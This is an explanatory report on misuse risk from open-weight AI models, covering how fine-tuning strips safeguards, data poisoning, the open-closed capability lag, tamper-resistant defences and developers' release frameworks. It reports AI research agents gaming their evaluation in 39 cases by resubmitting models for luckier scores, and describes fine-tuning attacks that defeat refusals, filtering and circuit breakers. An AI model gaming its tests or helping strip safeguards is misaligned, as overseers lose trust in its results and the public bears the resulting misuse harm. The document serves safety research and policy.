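These criminals used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not its most capable ones. On AISI's short hacking tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 does about as well as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released during the period the report covers.

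## How does greater capability change the stakes?

Once fine-tuning has removed a model's refusals, the harm someone can do with it depends on the model's knowledge and abilities. Developers keep adding to both, so the same cheap attack on the safeguards gives an attacker a more capable model each year. How much that matters depends on how many people would use the extra ability for harm, and on how well society has prepared by the time anyone can download a model that has it.

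### The safety gap

Researchers call the difference in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them the safety gap. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how it changes with a model's size. Ideally they would have asked realistic dangerous questions and had experts mark the answers, but they knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. They multiplied two substitutes instead:

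effective dangerous capability = knowledge × compliance.

Knowledge is the share of WMDP questions the model answers correctly. Compliance is the share of openly harmful requests it answers instead of refusing. To measure compliance, the researchers had a language model write 283 requests about biological weapons, 312 about chemical weapons and 516 about cyberattacks. Refusals could not lower the knowledge score, because the WMDP questions are harmless in themselves and the researchers took each answer from the probabilities the model gave to the four choices.

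One study tested five of Meta's Llama-3 models, with between 1 and 405 billion weights, and five of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models, with between 0.5 and 72 billion. The researchers removed the safeguards by fine-tuning on 51 examples. For all but the largest model, they also used a second technique that needs no training.

In the Llama family, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions rose with model size from about 55 to about 85 percent, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5 percent of the harmful biology requests, though one 70-billion-weight model complied more often. Without safeguards, the models complied with up to 95 percent. Accuracy multiplied by compliance therefore stayed below 0.05 for most of the original models, whatever their size, but rose steadily with size once the safeguards were removed. The Qwen models followed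 the same pattern.

Suppose every original model complied 5 percent of the time and every altered model 95 percent. The smallest Llama model's score would rise from 0.03 to 0.52, and the largest model's from 0.04 to 0.81. A developer who tested only the versions with safeguards would see almost no difference between the two models, although the larger one would be far more useful to an attacker once altered.

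The real growth is probably steeper than these scores suggest. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on WMDP's biology questions. The smallest Llama model scored about 9 points above that and the largest about 39, so the smallest may have had little dangerous knowledge to unlock.

Fine-tuning attacks also made the models' answers to harmless trivia questions worse, by 10 to 30 percentage points in most cases, but the drop was smaller in larger models. The technique that involved no training hardly affected these answers at any model size.

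Dombrowski and colleagues caution that two families of models can't establish a general rule, and that none of the models had defences designed to resist tampering. Their formula also assumes that a model does equally well on harmless and harmful questions. If it does worse on the harmful ones, the formula overstates the danger. And since WMDP tests knowledge, the results provide little evidence about whether a larger model is better at guiding someone through months of practical work.

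### What a safeguard is worth

A wider gap makes the same safeguard more valuable, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt a catastrophic attack with a model's help, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. On average, one attack would succeed every century. If a more capable model raised each person's chance to 1 in 10,000, one would succeed every decade on average, and the chance of at least one success within ten years would rise from about 10 percent to about 63 percent.

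Now add a safeguard that deters half the attempts. With the weaker model it prevents 0.005 successes a year, and with the stronger one 0.05. The safeguard is no better than before, but each attempt it deters was ten times as likely to succeed. A precaution that costs too much for one generation of models can therefore be worth its price for the next. In symbols, the harm a safeguard prevents each year is

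d × N × p × H,

where d is the fraction of attempts it deters, N the number of attempts, p the chance that an attempt succeeds and H the harm done by a success.

This formula assumes that people who are deterred give up. Some would carry on without the model, and then the safeguard removes only the model's contribution:

d × N × (p with the model − p without it) × H.

If an unaided attacker has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, the safeguard on the stronger model prevents 0.045 successes a year instead of 0.05. On a model that doesn't raise that chance, the safeguard prevents none. This calculation applies the marginal-risk argument, which can therefore be right about one model and wrong about its successor.

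The result depends heavily on N, which nobody knows. With 10 attempts a year instead of 1,000, even the stronger model leads to only 0.001 expected successes. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (2026) supports a low N for exotic weapons. It argues that terrorists have historically preferred technologies that are cheap, reliable and easy to adapt, and that many anticipated AI threats remain hypothetical. But a capable model could make a difficult method cheap and easy, so more people might try it, and N would rise along with p. If both rose tenfold, expected successes would rise a hundredfold.

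The attackers' skill matters just as much, because a few people can account for most of the danger, and an average can hide this. Suppose the stronger model raises the chance of success from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 for 990 novices, and from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 for the other 10 attackers, who are specialists. The expected total with the stronger model is still about 0.11 successes a year, but the specialists account for 91 percent of it. A safeguard that stops half the novices and none of the specialists would prevent less than 5 percent of the expected successes. Many tamper-resistant methods are safeguards of this kind, since they mainly make attacks more expensive and technically difficult.

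If the stronger model instead raised novices' chance to 1 in 1,000, novices would account for most of the danger, and the same safeguard would prevent about 45 percent of the total. A safeguard that experts can easily remove is therefore most useful when a model helps novices a great deal. The laboratory trial with models from mid-2025 found little sign of such a large benefit to novices, but it had too few successes to rule one out.

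The size of the harm can matter more than every other factor. If an attack succeeds 0.1 times a year on average, the expected toll is one death a year if each success kills 10 people, and 100,000 if each kills a million. Two people can therefore agree on every probability and still reach opposite conclusions about releasing a model, because one is thinking mainly about fraud and the other about pandemics.

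For rare catastrophes, none of these numbers can come from a record of past cases. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) warn against inferring future risks only from past experience, and point out that analysts can't assign probabilities to disasters they haven't thought of. They propose that analysts systematically generate and refine catastrophic scenarios before anyone estimates their likelihood.

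The Belfer Center's pre-mortem, which Stephen Casper and colleagues published on October 15, 2026, takes a similar approach. It examines how specific mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to the first major terrorist attack carried out with AI. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions of how such an attack may happen. Putting a date on these predictions makes it harder for anyone to claim after an attack that they had expected it all along. The main test of the predictions would be the attack itself. Until then, they can help identify mistakes to avoid, but they can't supply values for N and p.

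### How soon open models catch up

The example also leaves out the time between a closed model gaining a new ability and an open-weight model matching it. Until then, people can't freely fine-tune a model with that ability unless someone steals the closed model's weights. Recent estimates of this delay, called the open–closed lag, range from about three to ten months.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026. It combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model. For each day in that period, it found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. For example, the open-weight Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, which is between the scores of OpenAI's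 GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025).

These scores are uncertain enough that the estimated lag depends on what counts as catching up. The plausible range for Kimi K2.6 ran from 148.4 to 159.3. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open model's main score to be higher, the lag grew from four months to six.

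The choice of tests makes a bigger difference. *How far behind are open models* (2026) uses 17 tests to measure the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open model doing so. OpenAI's o1-preview reached several such scores in September 2024 and the open-weight DeepSeek R1 passed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The current lag was four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private tests.

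A likely explanation is that developers of open models train more heavily on material resembling the public tests. The US government's CAISI found signs of this in GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model of June 2026. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent on a public set of graduate-level science questions, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9. On a programming test that CAISI kept private, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7. The two tests also cover different subjects, so the comparison is only suggestive. Private tests may exaggerate the lag, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, some of which run them slightly badly.

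Most misuse depends on particular skills, so a lag in general ability is only a rough guide to misuse risk. In cybersecurity, the UK's AISI compared GLM-5.2 with closed models released four to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3. No comparable estimate exists for dangerous biology.

| Source | Ability and period | Lag |
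|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| *How far behind are open models* | General, 2026, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | General, 2026, private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| CAISI | General, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
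| AISI | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates also differ on whether the lag is shrinking. AISI earlier measured a lag of six to ten months in cybersecurity for open models released between January and September 2025, so by its tests the lag has shrunk. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* likewise reports that the lag narrowed over two years to between four and eight months. But *How far behind are open models* finds that the lag in general ability was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek R1 came out, and has grown since.

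When closed models improve quickly, an open model can be only a few months behind and still be much less capable than the best closed one. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on a widely used index, matched a closed model released only 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60.

All these figures also give the age of the closed models that today's open ones match, whereas a government planning its defences wants to know when open models will match today's best closed ones. AISI warned in July 2026 that its estimate could not predict whether open models would reproduce the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models had made that April. One of those models was Mythos Preview, which GLM-5.3 nearly matched at building exploits about five months later. That was a single skill, but it suggests that open models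 don't necessarily take longer to catch up after a sudden jump.

Epoch AI notes that closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable models. The figures can therefore understate the time between when an ability first exists and when it appears in open-weight models. Defenders benefit from that extra time only if the developer warns them or gives them access.

### A release cannot be undone

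Withdrawing an open-weight model has only a limited effect. Casper and colleagues note that the model becomes harder to get when companies stop hosting it, but people can keep using and sharing the copies they already have. People have fine-tuned thousands of the open-weight language models in circulation specifically to disable their safeguards.

The decision to release a model therefore covers everything people will later learn to do with it. A safety test before release measures what testers could get the model to do with the tools and methods they had at the time. For example, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower on mathematics problems when CAISI left out the short instruction the model's developer recommends. AISI thinks its figures slightly underestimate what open models can do in cybersecurity, because it did not try to get the best possible performance from them.

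Larger gains can come from new tools, such as the web access that helped gpt-oss in biology, or from further training, such as the fine-tuning that turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3. An attacker who downloads a model's weights today can apply techniques invented later.

As a second invented example, suppose that 1,000 people a year misuse a model, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success in the first year, and that better tools double that chance every year. Expected successes are 0.01 in the first year, 0.02 in the second and 0.16 in the fifth, for a total of 0.31 over five years. If the model is closed and the developer withdraws it after two years, the total is 0.03. If the weights are public, the developer can't prevent any of the remaining 0.28.

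The example exaggerates the old model's importance. Five years after its release, most attackers would have moved on to a newer and better model, and the old one would add little to what they could already do. The old release would therefore deserve less of the blame, but the danger would be no smaller. This reasoning also doesn't apply to whichever open model is the best available when a powerful new technique appears, since for a time there is no better model to replace it, and it can't be recalled.

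### Preparing during the lag

If open models will match any given ability within a year, withholding weights only postpones the problem. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (Helen Toner, 2025) bases a strategy on this. Toner was responding to a proposal to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding weights and building safeguards into models.

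Toner distinguishes the most capable model at any moment from a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid. Training the most capable model costs more every year, so a government can hope to keep track of the few companies that can afford it. But the cost of reaching a fixed level falls quickly once somebody has reached it. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of leading models within a year.

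She compares this with a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch the mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that controlling real nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was somewhat enforceable only because the weapons depend on a scarce physical material.

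Toner proposes treating the lag as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. For cyberattacks, she suggests helping power and water operators improve their security, and building the best available models into defensive software before attackers have equivalent models. For biological attacks, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens. She offers these as sketches, since she is not an expert in either field.

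Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases of new abilities by months or years, which Toner supports, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. In her view, the buffer for models that help novices make known biological threats had already begun in 2025, because OpenAI had warned that its models were close to having that ability.

Others had argued for adaptation before her. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) observed that controlling which systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control obstructs good uses as well as bad ones. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected part of society's defences against AI and say that it "must become central". They see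 alignment as only one defence among many. They also expect the pace at which AI transforms society to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in AI.

That last expectation is a problem for their own proposal, because organisations that are slow to change will also be slow to defend themselves, while a small group of attackers can adopt a new model as soon as it appears. A critic of open releases quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* (2026) objects that a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week and a hospital cannot. Supporters of open models reply that the same models protect people. The model-sharing company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, and its chief executive says that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more.

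In software security, some defenders have little time to respond. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The lag before open models acquire a skill does not directly protect users here, because GLM-5.3 already has the skill. Their protection depends on how quickly a fix reaches their computers after it becomes public, and Firefox's developers can shorten that interval.

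Other defences are harder to speed up. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country needs 24 months to secure its hospitals against a new kind of attack, and that open models acquire the necessary ability six months after closed ones. The hospitals are then exposed for 18 months. At a rate of 0.1 successful attacks a year, the expected number over that period is 0.15. Delaying the open release by another six months, or forecasting the ability six months sooner, cuts the exposure to 12 months and the expected number to 0.10. Either measure prevents a third of the expected harm, but only if the country starts work when the warning comes rather than after the first attack.

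On these assumptions, restriction and resilience depend on each other. A delay helps most if work on slow defences has already begun, and those defences may not be ready in time without it. Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short, or that someone may find a way to make already released models much better at hacking. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances". She still favours adaptation, arguing that an indefinite ban would become more invasive and less effective every year, so a society that relied on one would eventually face the same threats unprepared.

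## Will safeguards work on more capable models?

A safeguard that took attackers months to remove would give society extra time to prepare, but researchers have tested most of the known methods only on small models. Whether the results carry over to more capable models depends on how much larger the models get, how much attackers' tools and funding improve, and how much more effort attackers will spend on breaking a more capable model. Researchers have often measured the effect of model size, but have done very little to measure attackers' skill or what attackers stand to gain.

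### Larger models learn harmful behaviour from less data

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight series, with between 1.5 and 72 billion weights. At most 2 percent of the training data was harmful. The researchers scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, before and after training, and fitted the increase to

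increase in score = α + β · log N.

Here N is the number of weights, and α depends on the model series and the share of harmful data. By the end of training, β was 0.063 (p = 0.001). If the logarithm is natural, a model ten times as large gained about 0.15 more from the same data. Larger models also picked up political bias faster. They seemed to learn a hidden habit of writing insecure code faster too, but that result was not statistically significant.

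In Google's Gemma 2 series, by contrast, larger models learned less of the harmful behaviour. Bowen and colleagues suggest this may be because the smallest model is unusually easy to corrupt.

This trend applies to small amounts of harmful data. In TamperBench's few runs on larger models, where the attacker could use unlimited harmful data, size made little consistent difference. So size may mainly affect how much harmful data an attack needs. That is a serious problem for a company that screens its customers' training data, since the few harmful examples its filter misses will do more damage to a larger model. It matters less for open weights, because someone who downloads the model doesn't have to hide their training data from anyone.

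Bowen and colleagues offer two explanations. Larger models may learn everything from fewer examples, or their safety training may be easier to remove. Comparing how fast they learn harmful and harmless habits would help distinguish between these explanations. None of the 24 models had a defence designed to resist tampering, so the experiment did not test how such defences scale.

### Working out or looking up what the filter removed

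Data filtering works only if a model can't infer the removed information from what remains. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this with five tasks in which the training documents gave only indirect evidence of a fact. In one task, a model worked out that an unnamed city was Paris and used this to answer other questions, without writing out any reasoning. The ability was unreliable, particularly in smaller models. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o learned facts about invented chatbots and could then infer which of them had produced sample replies in its training data. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of this ability.

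These results suggest that larger models are better at filling gaps, but the tasks were far easier than reconstructing a dangerous skill. The model already knew about Paris and only had to recognise it. To recover a filtered laboratory method, it would have to work out many connected steps that it had never seen together. Casper and colleagues list as open questions whether models can learn dangerous abilities from harmless data and how this changes with scale.

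A model can also search for knowledge it lacks. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered questions well once they had the relevant text. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether, when both have search tools, a large model that doesn't know a field does worse than one that does. They think the model without the knowledge might do worse, because human experts are better than outsiders at finding answers in their own field.

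Rathi and Radford warn that sufficiently capable models might learn a subject that was filtered from their training data using only a few examples found through search. They argue that filtering would still help, because the model would have to reason about the subject at length, and a safety classifier could check that reasoning. This argument is good when applied to closed models, but someone who has downloaded a model's weights can run it without a classifier.

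### Filters may have to become more accurate

Developers usually train larger models on more text, which will contain more hazardous documents. A filter that misses 2 percent of them leaves 200 in the training data if there were 10,000 to begin with, and 2,000 if there were 100,000. To keep the number at 200 in the larger dataset, the filter's miss rate would have to fall to 0.2 percent.

Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. If that also holds for hazardous knowledge, filters will have to become more accurate with each generation of models. But the evidence is about text written to corrupt a model, and learning a technical subject may take far more documents.

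Better filters also require better labels. Rathi and Radford got theirs from models far more capable than the ones they were training, but the developer of the world's most capable model has no stronger model to provide them. One alternative is to set an imperfect filter to remove too much. In their experiments on models with up to 521 million weights, this worked better on larger models because they could learn the permitted subjects from less text. It still made the models somewhat worse at those subjects.

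### What defence and attack cost at larger sizes

Defences that simulate attacks during training need more compute as models grow. TAR's simulated attacks add up to 48,000 training steps for each subject it protects. The compute needed for each step rises roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so protecting a model with 800 billion weights would take about a hundred times as much compute as protecting the eight-billion-weight model in the original experiment. O'Brien and colleagues decided against using TAR even on models with 6.9 billion weights, partly because it was delicate and needed so much compute.

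As models grow, though, TAR could require less compute relative to pretraining. If a developer increases both the weights and the training text a hundredfold, pretraining takes about 10,000 times as much compute, while TAR's 48,000 steps take only 100 times as much. This relative saving would disappear if a larger model needed many more or much longer simulated attacks. Researchers have tested most tamper-resistant methods on models with about eight billion weights or fewer, so these figures for larger models are extrapolations.

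Filtering should also take a smaller share of the computing power in larger models. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their classifier used 0.83 percent as much computing power as training the model. The computing power needed for the classifier depends on the amount of text, while that needed for training depends on the amount of text multiplied by the number of weights. The same classifier would therefore use only about 0.08 percent as much as training for a model ten times as large. The share would not fall this way if the classifier had to grow along with the model. Mistakes also waste more computing power in larger models. Casper and colleagues note that a developer may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again.

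Attacks also cost more on larger models, but they are very cheap to begin with. Bowen and colleagues' runs took three to nine hours on at most four GPUs, so even the largest model needed no more than 36 GPU-hours. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps cost tens of dollars. If that cost rose in proportion to the number of weights, the same attack on a model a hundred times as large would cost thousands of dollars, which a criminal group could easily afford.

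### Defences built in during pretraining

The best evidence that safeguards might improve with scale comes from methods applied during pretraining. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested one called GRAM. Like selective gradient masking, GRAM confines most of what the model learns about a sensitive subject to weights that the developer can later delete, but it gives each subject its own small module. Text on a subject always updates that subject's module but updates the shared weights only some of the time.

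| Work | Model sizes | What changed as models grew |
|---|---|---|
| Roland and colleagues | 50 million to 5 billion weights | Filtering and GRAM removed more of the subject and better resisted a small attack |
| Rathi and Radford | 61 million to 1.8 billion | Filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones on the removed subject |
| Shilov and colleagues | 8 million to 64 million | Less knowledge from unlabelled text leaked into the weights that the developer keeps |
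| Glarou and Jaggi | Several sizes, including 1 billion | Suppressing a subject during pretraining gave more resistance for the same loss of quality |

Roland and colleagues measure what a model knows about a subject with a compute ratio:

compute ratio = (training an ordinary model needs to predict the subject equally well) / (the ordinary model's full training).

The ordinary model is the same size as the defended model and trains on all the data. A ratio of 0.1 means the defended model predicts text on the subject only as well as the ordinary model did a tenth of the way through its training. For removed subjects, this ratio fell as models grew.

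The researchers' suggested explanation is that a small model trained on virology papers improves mostly by learning general features of language, which it could also learn from other text. A larger model has already learned those features, so more of its improvement comes from learning virology, which a filter can prevent.

GRAM and selective gradient masking also reduce the damage from documents that a filter misses. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of their data, the compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. In Shilov and colleagues' Spanish experiment, leakage into the weights they kept was at most 2 percent in the largest model, even when 40 percent of the Spanish text was unlabelled. But telling Spanish from English is much easier than telling dangerous biology from ordinary biology, and the researchers describe their results as a proof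 of concept.

These trends don't establish that a larger filtered model is safer. The compute ratio compares models of the same size, but an attacker cares about a model's absolute capability. Rathi and Radford's filtered models still got better at medicine as they grew, only more slowly than unfiltered ones. If filtering makes training on a subject s times less efficient, a filtered model trained with computing power C predicts text on that subject about as well as an unfiltered model trained with C/s. If s stayed at 30, the value Rathi and Radford measured for document filtering, using 30 times as much computing power would cancel out the filter's effect. To keep the model's knowledge of the subject constant, s would have to grow as fast as C.

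The evidence on resistance to fine-tuning is weaker still. Roland and colleagues gave their simulated attacker about half a million tokens on each removed subject regardless of model size, but they trained larger models on more data. If the four subjects always had equal shares of that data, the attacker had about a fifth as much text on a subject as the smallest ordinary model was trained on, but only about one five-hundredth as much as the largest. Larger models would therefore probably have looked more resistant even if they relearned just as easily. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker with much more data could recover some of the removed knowledge.

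Rathi and Radford instead measured how much fine-tuning a filtered model needed to match an unfiltered one. As models grew, this amount fell as a share of pretraining compute, though the absolute amount could still have risen. For example, if a model took 100 times as much compute to pretrain and the attacker's share fell from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the attack would take ten times as much compute. They also found that filtering's advantage over unlearning grew with model size.

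Measured resistance can also depend on how researchers set up the test, as Rosati and colleagues found with filtered models. The largest model in the table has five billion weights, while Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion, about 80 times as many. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse at larger sizes if models learn to use the few dangerous samples that get through the filter. Results for language models also may not apply to other kinds of model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* reports that relatively little retraining could undo filtering in the protein models it examined.

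### Combining several defences

If one safeguard isn't enough, a developer can use several. Suppose a closed model has three, each of which fails against a tenth of attacks. If their failures are independent, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three.

This arithmetic doesn't apply to someone who has the weights and can remove the safeguards one at a time. They can switch off the classifier with no effort and fine-tune away the refusals with very little, leaving only data filtering. The total effort is at most the sum of the effort needed to remove each layer, and it may be less, since a single fine-tuning run can weaken several layers at once. Even O'Brien and colleagues' combination of filtering and circuit breakers was defeated by fine-tuning the model and then supplying the text that had been filtered out.

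Layers are therefore most useful when the developer keeps control of some of them. A company could offer the public a filtered model and trusted users the full one without pretraining both from scratch. Rathi and Radford found that further training could restore the filtered material fairly efficiently, though they think this would still be quite expensive for an attacker.

### Safety research by AI agents

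AI may also help defenders. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in models with two to seven billion weights. The behaviours included deception, flattery and complying with jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get round a model's refusals). For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading earlier research, proposing and testing training methods, and sharing the results.

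On each safety test, the researchers measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

improvement = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before).

The researchers combined the tests by taking the geometric mean of the improvements, which is zero if any improvement is zero. An agent therefore couldn't get a good score by solving one test and ignoring the others. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

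For all ten problems, the best methods improved scores on a separate test that the agents had never seen. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When 28 experienced safety researchers proposed ideas for seven of the problems, the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150. But the comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and each winning agent method was the best of roughly 150.

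In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on an alignment test, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. This is some evidence that AI can help improve models more capable than itself, at least on problems that researchers can already measure.

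Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an earlier project in which agents closed 97 percent of a performance gap for about $18,000. Closing the whole gap would have meant matching a model trained on correct answers.

The agents in these experiments were never asked to make a model resist fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues' jailbreak tests used a fixed set of prompt attacks, whereas someone with the weights can study the finished defence and change the model until the defence fails. The researchers did not even test whether their improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

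Agents could work on tamper resistance if their tests included fine-tuning attacks, but the tests would take a lot of compute. TamperBench runs 360 attacks per model, so testing 150 candidate defences at that rate would take 54,000. Agents might find ways to reduce that number, but they would still have to finish before the model's release, while attackers could keep using their own agents afterwards.

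The agents may also produce defences that look effective but aren't. Chen and colleagues checked 1,601 methods and caught agents cheating on 39, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research could contain serious errors that neither humans nor agents notice, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. This risk is especially high for tamper resistance, because a defence can do well in its designers' tests and fail in later ones, as TAR and RepNoise did.

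### More capable attackers and more valuable targets

Experiments such as those with RepNoise and TamperBench mostly vary the attacker's budget. OpenAI assumed a skilled attacker in its tests of gpt-oss, but none of these studies measured how much better an experienced person would do than a beginner with the same equipment.

AI agents may make that difference matter less. Chen and colleagues' agents designed training runs, chose data and learned from failures for $4 an hour, which are skills an attacker also needs. Anthropic can refuse to let its models help with an attack, but it has no such control over open-weight models. The experiment did not test whether agents make removing safeguards much easier for beginners, so that claim is still an extrapolation.

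A more valuable target changes how much an attacker will pay. Suppose removing a safeguard raises a criminal's chance of success by Δp, and a success is worth V to him. If he cares only about money, he will pay up to

Δp × V.

In an invented example where Δp is 1 percent and V is $1 million, he will pay up to $10,000. If a more capable model raises Δp to 10 percent and makes crimes worth $10 million possible, he will pay up to $1 million. Removing the safeguard would then have to cost a hundred times as much to deter him. The experiments on model size provide no estimates of Δp or V for real attackers, and a government or terrorist group may be willing to pay far more than any financial return would justify.

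## How do developers and governments decide whether to release weights?

Nobody has yet shown that a safeguard on a highly capable model can survive an attacker who has the model's weights. The most important safety decision about an open-weight model is therefore whether to release its weights. Developers make that decision themselves in both the United States and the European Union, but the EU attaches legal duties to it.

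### What developers publish about their tests

Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports of ten widely downloaded families of language models from 2025, each from a different organisation. They looked for five safeguards that still matter once the weights are public: curating the training data for safety, training the model to resist tampering, testing it after tampering, releasing it in stages, and making its copies traceable.

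| Home of the developer | Model families | Reports that mention curating data for safety | Reports of a tampering test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 | 5 | 1 (gpt-oss) |
| China | 4 | 1 (Alibaba's Qwen3) | 0 |
| South Korea | 1 | 0 | 0 |

None of the ten reports mentioned the other three safeguards. The list included no European developers, but two appear in a second group, which covers image and video generators that people often use for deepfakes. Germany's Black Forest Labs wrote a few sentences about data curation, and Britain's Stability AI mentioned none of the five safeguards.

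Developers may take precautions they don't report, and Casper and colleagues did not assess the quality of the reported ones. Some of the data curation applied to later training, although filtering slows an attacker most when it is done in pretraining.

At least two developers have published accounts of tampering tests they ran before releasing a model's weights. OpenAI did so for gpt-oss, using malicious fine-tuning, and the American company Thinking Machines did so for Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion weights released on July 15, 2026. According to the *Inkling Model Card* (Thinking Machines, 2026), the company tested versions with the refusals suppressed to estimate what the model could do without safeguards. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (Thinking Machines, 2026) also describes a fine-tuning study designed to bring out the model's worst-case abilities, and tests by four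 outside organisations. The company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. The model card gives this conclusion but no scores for the altered versions, so it is harder for outsiders to check than OpenAI's.

The card does compare how well the unaltered models refuse. On one common test of harmful requests, Inkling and five other open-weight models all scored between 98.5 and 99.8 percent. On a harder test with adversarial prompts, the same six ranged from 36.0 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 78.0 percent for Inkling. A developer that published only the first score would make its model look as safe as the others. Neither score predicts how a model will behave after fine-tuning.

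Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.3, and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which calls worst-case testing under malicious fine-tuning a necessary step before an open release. The framework's account of how Z.ai released GLM-5.3 mentions safety evaluations and vetted security partners, but no such test. Anthropic's researchers later removed the model's safety restrictions and found that it complied with every harmful request in one set of tests, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*.

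### What happens at a capability threshold

Several developers have set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous skill at which they promise stronger safeguards. When a closed model reaches one, its developer can add filters and vet customers, as Anthropic did with Fable and Mythos. Neither measure works once the weights are public, so a developer considering release must either show that the model stays below the threshold even after malicious fine-tuning or keep the weights private. OpenAI chose to show this for gpt-oss. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 ruled out releasing any model that would significantly help someone carry out one of the catastrophes it listed, unless Meta could first reduce the risk.

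Concordia AI and Z.ai have written the most detailed rules for open weights. They argue that developers should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced attacker could make it do through fine-tuning, and should set its threshold lower than a closed model's. A model crosses the threshold when the combined risk from where people will use it, who might misuse it, and what it can do exceeds society's ability to withstand the harm. A model that is acceptable in a well-prepared society could therefore be unacceptable in a less prepared one.

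The result places the model in one of three zones:

- **Green:** the developer publishes the weights, because the risk is broadly acceptable even from versions that someone has maliciously fine-tuned.
- **Yellow:** the developer restricts access or releases the model in stages.
- **Red:** the developer suspends the release. If it discovers only afterwards that a model belongs here, it can't take the weights back, and others have to limit the damage.

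The framework gives no figure for how much lower the threshold should be and relies on a "holistic judgment" of the four factors, so two developers could follow it faithfully and put the same model in different zones. Z.ai would also be judging its own releases.

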